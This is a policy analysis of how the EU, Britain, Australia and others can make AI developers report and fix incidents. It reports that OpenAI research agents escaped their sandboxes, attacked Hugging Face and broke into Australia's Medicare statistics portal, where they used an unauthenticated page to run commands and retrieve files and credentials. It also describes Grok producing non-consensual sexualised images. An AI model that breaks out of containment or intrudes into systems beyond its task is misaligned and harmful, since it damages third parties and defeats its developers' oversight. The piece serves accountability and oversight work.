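It isn't obvious that this is a "serious incident". According to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

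- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in alone isn't on the list. The sorting machines are working again, so the disruption wasn't irreversible, and a parcel depot may not count as critical infrastructure. Two days of lost business might count as serious harm to property. The copied addresses may be the best argument for a report, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the developer or the parcel company had failed in its duty.

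The Code makes it harder for a company to justify staying silent, since it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It is also unsettled whether the Code can extend the Act's definition in this way. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) says that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic have filed reports. But a company may report as a precaution without accepting that the law required it to.

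The harder problem is that the Act may not apply to an unreleased model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. It concludes that the Act may not cover an unreleased model, but treats the point as open to interpretation. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) likewise reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers testing.

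The Commission has counterarguments. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines start a model's life cycle at its main pretraining run, and Arab48 reports that Virkkunen says the rules cover that whole cycle. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that an exception for purely internal use doesn't extend to systemic-risk models. But that passage concerns a model built into a system that the company makes available or puts into service, so it may not help much with a test that ran only in California.

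The answer probably depends on which model the agents were using. If the developer already sold that model in Europe, a later test of it would be hard to exclude. If the developer planned to release it in the summer, the Commission could rely on its life-cycle argument, though a court might disagree. The Commission's case would be weakest for a research model that the developer never meant to release, which is the kind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on.

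The Commission might avoid part of this dispute by looking at the developer's released models. If they were built with the same training methods and test environments as the research model, it could ask whether the company had properly assessed the risks of developing them. But the Commission's strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, would be of little use against the research model itself, which was never on the market.

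If the Act does apply, the Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns of its model's role. Counting calendar days, the first report would be due as follows:

| What the break-in led to | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | March 3 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | March 6 |
| A death | 10 days | March 11 |
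| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | March 16 |

The developer should therefore report the breach by March 6. If it reported that day and the incident remained unresolved, updates would be due by April 3 and May 1. If it resolved the incident on May 10, the final report would be due by July 9. For a company that has not signed the Code, the only deadline would be "without undue delay".

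These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day limit would have expired on July 25, two weeks after the attack began. Its agents' earlier escapes to the internet, in May and June, are not known to have caused any of the listed harms. Like SB 53, the European rules probably wouldn't have required a report while the fault was still easy to fix.

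### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers took effect. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a July 31 Reuters report in The Financial Express, says both companies had briefed the Commission on the incidents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests, according to Huxiu. One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about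 copyright and training data. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them.

On October 9, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily handed over insufficient.

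The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on November 6. Virkkunen explained that it had seen their incident reports but still lacked an overall picture. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices directly concerns repairs, and a false or incomplete answer could lead to a fine.

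The Commission received the companies' replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests the Commission may use that argument to get around the research exemption. Its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an evaluation, a required measure or a fine under these rules.

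### How strong the powers are

On paper, these are probably the strongest powers any public body has to make frontier developers fix their models. The Commission can choose its own experts, demand access for them and require a remedy. By contrast, the NTSB can't give orders, California has to go through a court, and METR had to accept OpenAI's terms. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a US address doesn't put a developer out of the EU's reach, and that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

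The American government can act faster, however, as the Commerce Department's June order against two Anthropic models showed. The Commission's procedure gives companies more warning and better rights of defence, so it will usually take longer. By the time the Commission asked how OpenAI had changed its practices, the company's second training pause had been over for five weeks. An evaluation in 2027 may examine a model the company has already replaced.

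Staffing is another problem. The AI Office had a little over 125 people in 2025, and only some of them worked on the safety of the most advanced models. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist appointed as lead adviser on matters including model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Part-time advisers can help design a test, but following up dozens of repairs at several companies requires permanent staff. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on self-declarations.

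The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A tariff could cost European exporters far more than a fine would cost OpenAI. The Commission fined Google knowing that Trump objected to such cases, so it won't necessarily back down. But it may prefer binding commitments to a model's withdrawal, which makes it more important that somebody checks the commitments.

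The Commission can act only on what it knows, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Virkkunen admitted in Lisbon that it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A power to demand documents doesn't help if nobody recorded the event or knows to ask about it. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. These could bring in evidence that a developer hasn't noticed or would rather not share.

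## Governments abroad: the limits placed on Grok and the Australian Medicare inquiry

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results in public, so no whistleblower was needed to find the fault. Several foreign governments threatened xAI or blocked the chatbot, and within weeks the company had restricted the feature. Australia was in a weaker position after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health-statistics portal in June. The fault lay in training that OpenAI ran internally, and the government learned of the break-in only when OpenAI reported it nearly 12 weeks later.

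### The limits on Grok

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. That number is an estimate, not a minimum, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's images over 11 days.

X at first blamed its users for the problem. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), about an investigation by Britain's communications regulator, quotes a statement from the start of January in which X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as people who uploaded it. The warning did not change the feature. The table shows what followed.

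| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | India gave X 72 hours to report on its response | |
| January 5 | Ofcom demanded an explanation by January 9 | |
| January 8 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok | |
| January 9 | | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocked Grok | |
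| January 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X | |
| January 14 | California opened an investigation | Said Grok on X would stop putting real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images by location where they are illegal |
| January 23 | Malaysia lifted its block | |
| January 26 | The Commission opened formal proceedings against X | |
| February 1 | Indonesia lifted its block, with conditions | |
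| October 14 | Ofcom said it was moving to a decision | By this date, had fixed a gap in X's age checks and restricted the separate Grok app in Britain |
| December 2 | An EU ban on "nudifier" AI took effect | |

The January 9 restriction did little to protect the people in the photographs. Paying users could still use Grok to digitally undress strangers, and anyone could do so in the separate Grok app. The January 14 restriction also covered paying users, but only on X.

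Journalists could test these claims within hours because they needed only an account and a photograph. The Guardian found that the separate app still turned pictures of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and that the videos could be posted on X. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain sent Grok pictures of themselves and one another, asked for sexualised versions, and told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance with so few requests. A better filter was possible, since OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or similar requests.

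Malaysia restored access to Grok four days before the second round of Reuters tests, after its regulator accepted that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia restored it four days after that round, based on a letter from X listing the steps it was taking. Indonesian officials promised to keep checking and to block Grok again if X broke its commitments. Grok may have behaved better in Jakarta than it did for reporters in London and New York, but neither government is known to have published test results showing this.

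### Whether the threats caused the changes

Every restriction on Grok came after a legal threat. The warning to users was the only measure that came before Ofcom's demand, and even that seems to have followed India's. It is hard to tell what the threats achieved, because there is no restriction introduced without one for comparison. X was also facing public anger, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Musk's company might have limited the image tools on January 9 even without Ofcom's deadline that day. On January 14 two countries were blocking Grok and Ofcom was investigating, but California also opened its investigation that day, so domestic pressure may have mattered as much as foreign pressure.

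The places where a restriction applies are better evidence of why a company imposed it than the date it began. People around the world were angry about the images, but X said it would block some of them only in countries that prohibit them, most likely because of the law. The same reasoning applies to new limits on the separate Grok app, which stop users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with it, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, a Reuters report.

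The clearest case of a regulator getting a problem fixed drew much less attention. While gathering evidence on Grok, Ofcom discovered that accounts that had not proved their age could sometimes still see pornography on X. X changed its systems after Ofcom raised the problem. There had been no public outcry about this gap, so Ofcom's account of why X closed it is easy to believe, although regulators like to take credit for improvements.

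### What the investigations had produced by December

Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. By mid-October, nine months after the case began, it had done neither. Ofcom (2026) said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the Online Safety Act. If it suspects a breach, it must first send X a provisional view and consider the reply, so a final decision was still not close.

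Ofcom has dropped age checks from its main investigation of X but will continue to monitor them, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. The rest of the case concerns how X handles illegal content and complaints. Ofcom has said that it can't investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. It can enforce age checks on pornography on the app, which probably explains why xAI's new British limits are about pornography. A picture that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent may not count as pornography.

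Ofcom has a better method of checking repairs in another dispute with X, over terrorist and hate content. In May X promised to review reports of such content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X must send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year, and Ofcom is comparing them with its own tests. X met both targets in the first quarter, but Ofcom was still worried about how well X removed illegal posts. A moderator can review a post within a day and wrongly leave it up. Targets for AI developers, such as a 30-minute limit on responding to alerts, could have the same weakness.

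Vergnolle reports that the Commission's case against X over Grok was also undecided on December 3. The case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. She notes that X's published risk reports had never mentioned Grok. If she is right, part of the case could be fairly simple, because the Commission could conclude that X had failed to assess the risk without judging how good the safeguards were.

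Critics think the Commission is too hesitant. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the act and fines against only three companies, one of them €120 million for X in an earlier case. The Commission replies that its decisions have to withstand legal challenges, and that it wants better services more than fines. That week it had closed a case against Meta after the company promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report.

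A decision against X could do more to get Grok repaired than a fine would. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, apparently in the earlier case. When a large platform breaks its risk duties under the act, its plan must include independent audits of whether it has carried the plan out. The Commission could therefore have Grok's repairs checked this way, but only after finishing a case that was already ten months old.

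European legislators wrote a clearer rule. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes the December ban, which covers AI tools that produce sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. A tester who gets such an image from a tool has already gathered much of the evidence needed under the ban, whereas the older law requires the Commission to show that X managed a risk badly.

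### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in California), it turned to the Medicare statistics site. It found that the public reporting page would pass commands to the server without requiring a password. It used this to read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file.

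OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during the search of past activity that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Four weeks later, on September 10, the company emailed Services Australia at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the agency would have noticed a phone call sooner.

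Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, and that the government would also investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

OpenAI's accounts of the damage don't quite agree. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its apology of September 28, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the email could have left stolen passwords or keys in use for another 18 days.

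The apology also covers incidents at three other public bodies. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get round access controls, and seem to have downloaded only public material. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models had accessed anyone's medical records.

### What OpenAI promised in Sydney

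Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted to question Altman on October 6. He declined, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

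Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and keep them informed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. The company would also search its agents' activity back to November 2025 for other breaches and add monitoring while it trained new models. A week earlier, OpenAI had promised a task force with independent Australian experts to recommend better ways of notifying governments, and credits to help Australian organisations pay for cyber defence, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

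Australians will be able to see whether the task force meets and who receives the credits. The other promises are harder to check. "Immediately" could mean the hour when a monitor raises an alert or the day when lawyers approve an email, and Australia can find out which only after another breach. OpenAI said, according to Information Age, that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search for old breaches and using about 7,000 specialised chips to go through some 50 petabytes of records. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further cases involving Australian websites. He may be right, but OpenAI holds the records, and Anthropic's own first search missed an incident.

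Services Australia could at least repair its own server, and its staff began in September. The repair protects the site from criminals as well as AI agents, but it doesn't stop an agent that can't find a statistic from breaking into another site to get it.

In its apology, OpenAI mentioned tighter network restrictions, wider monitoring and controls to block live internet access. The block on internet access matters most, because it would keep an agent from reaching Medicare. But OpenAI's new arrangement for offline training followed the escape of September 20, which happened three days before Albanese spoke publicly, so Australian pressure was at most one reason for it. Neither the government nor the committee is known to have had anyone test these changes.

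### Which laws applied

In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. The federal Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The offence can apply when someone abroad accesses a computer in Australia, so being based in San Francisco is probably not a strong defence for OpenAI. Lack of intent is a stronger one, because a prosecutor has to prove that the accused meant to get access and knew that it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says it did not intend this. A court can also find a company at fault if its culture tolerated the offence, but that would be hard to argue here because staff don't appear to have noticed the June break-in until August.

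The duty to report breaches also fitted the case poorly. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to give notice when someone obtains personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Any such duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data, and nobody has found that the agent saw personal information.

A rapid government review proposed to fill both gaps. Albanese presented its 18 recommendations on November 10. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that cites the BBC, says they include compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed deadlines and a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this crime if it developed a model that did harm and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

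Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company whose employee or agent pays a bribe for its benefit is guilty unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a director knew. An AI version could give developers a strong reason to finish their repairs. A developer would struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable steps if it knew its agents had escaped once, but it left the route open and lost control of them again.

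*Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backs all 18 recommendations. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will also create an AI safety regulator. But the government doesn't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027, and a new crime would not normally apply to events in June 2026. At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would welcome compulsory reporting, but neither was responding to a proposal for criminal liability.

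### Market access and its limits

A government can penalize a foreign company for refusing to fix a product by keeping that product out of its market. The table compares the two cases.

| What helps a government | Grok's images | The Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty product is on sale in the country | Yes | No; OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia, but the model at fault was for internal use |
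| A clear offence | Yes for sexual images of children; for images of adults, it varies by country | Unauthorised access is a crime, but intent is hard to prove |
| A power to block | Indonesia and Malaysia used theirs; Ofcom needs a court | A block on ChatGPT would not keep agents off Australian websites |
| Outsiders can test the fault | Yes, with an account and a photograph | No; OpenAI has the model and the records |

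A national block keeps people in the country from using a product, but the developer's agents can still visit websites there. Services Australia could refuse traffic from OpenAI's computers, but the agents could still go through other companies' browsing and download services, as they did at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

Whether a developer agrees to a government's demand also depends on what the repair costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $4 million a month in a country. If switching off an image feature there costs it $500,000 a month, it would rather do that than lose the whole market. Now suppose the government wants the developer to cut all its training off from the internet, which would slow its research at a cost of $40 million a month. The developer doesn't train a separate model for each country, so it can't make this change for one country alone,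 and leaving would be cheaper. More than ten governments with markets of that size would have to make the same demand before the developer was better off agreeing.

Governments can also pressure the companies that distribute a product. When the EU's ban took effect in December, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they protect users from nudifier tools. A small developer in a distant country may ignore the Commission, but it loses most of its customers if the app stores drop it. This pressure works only on products that are on sale, so it would not have affected OpenAI's research model.

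A government that uses these powers also risks a dispute with the United States. Vergnolle describes American pressure over the EU's enforcement of its digital rules, and Australia had already annoyed Washington with its restrictions on social media. The Australian government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and enforcement could discourage them. But it has some leverage, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for changes to Australian copyright law to encourage data centres and model training there. Information Age reports that government security agencies favour local training because it would give the state "access and influence" over leading models. If parliament changes the law, it could require any developer that trains in Australia to let inspectors test its sandboxes, though they would still not see what the same company did in California.

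Britain would have had the same trouble as Australia if an agent had entered one of its health service's computers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the gaps in British law on AI, which include the lack of a legal right of access to models, controls on internal training, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a system. Ofcom could get X to close a hole in its age checks because X offers its service to people in Britain and Ofcom could demand the evidence. No British regulator has comparable powers over a test inside an American laboratory.
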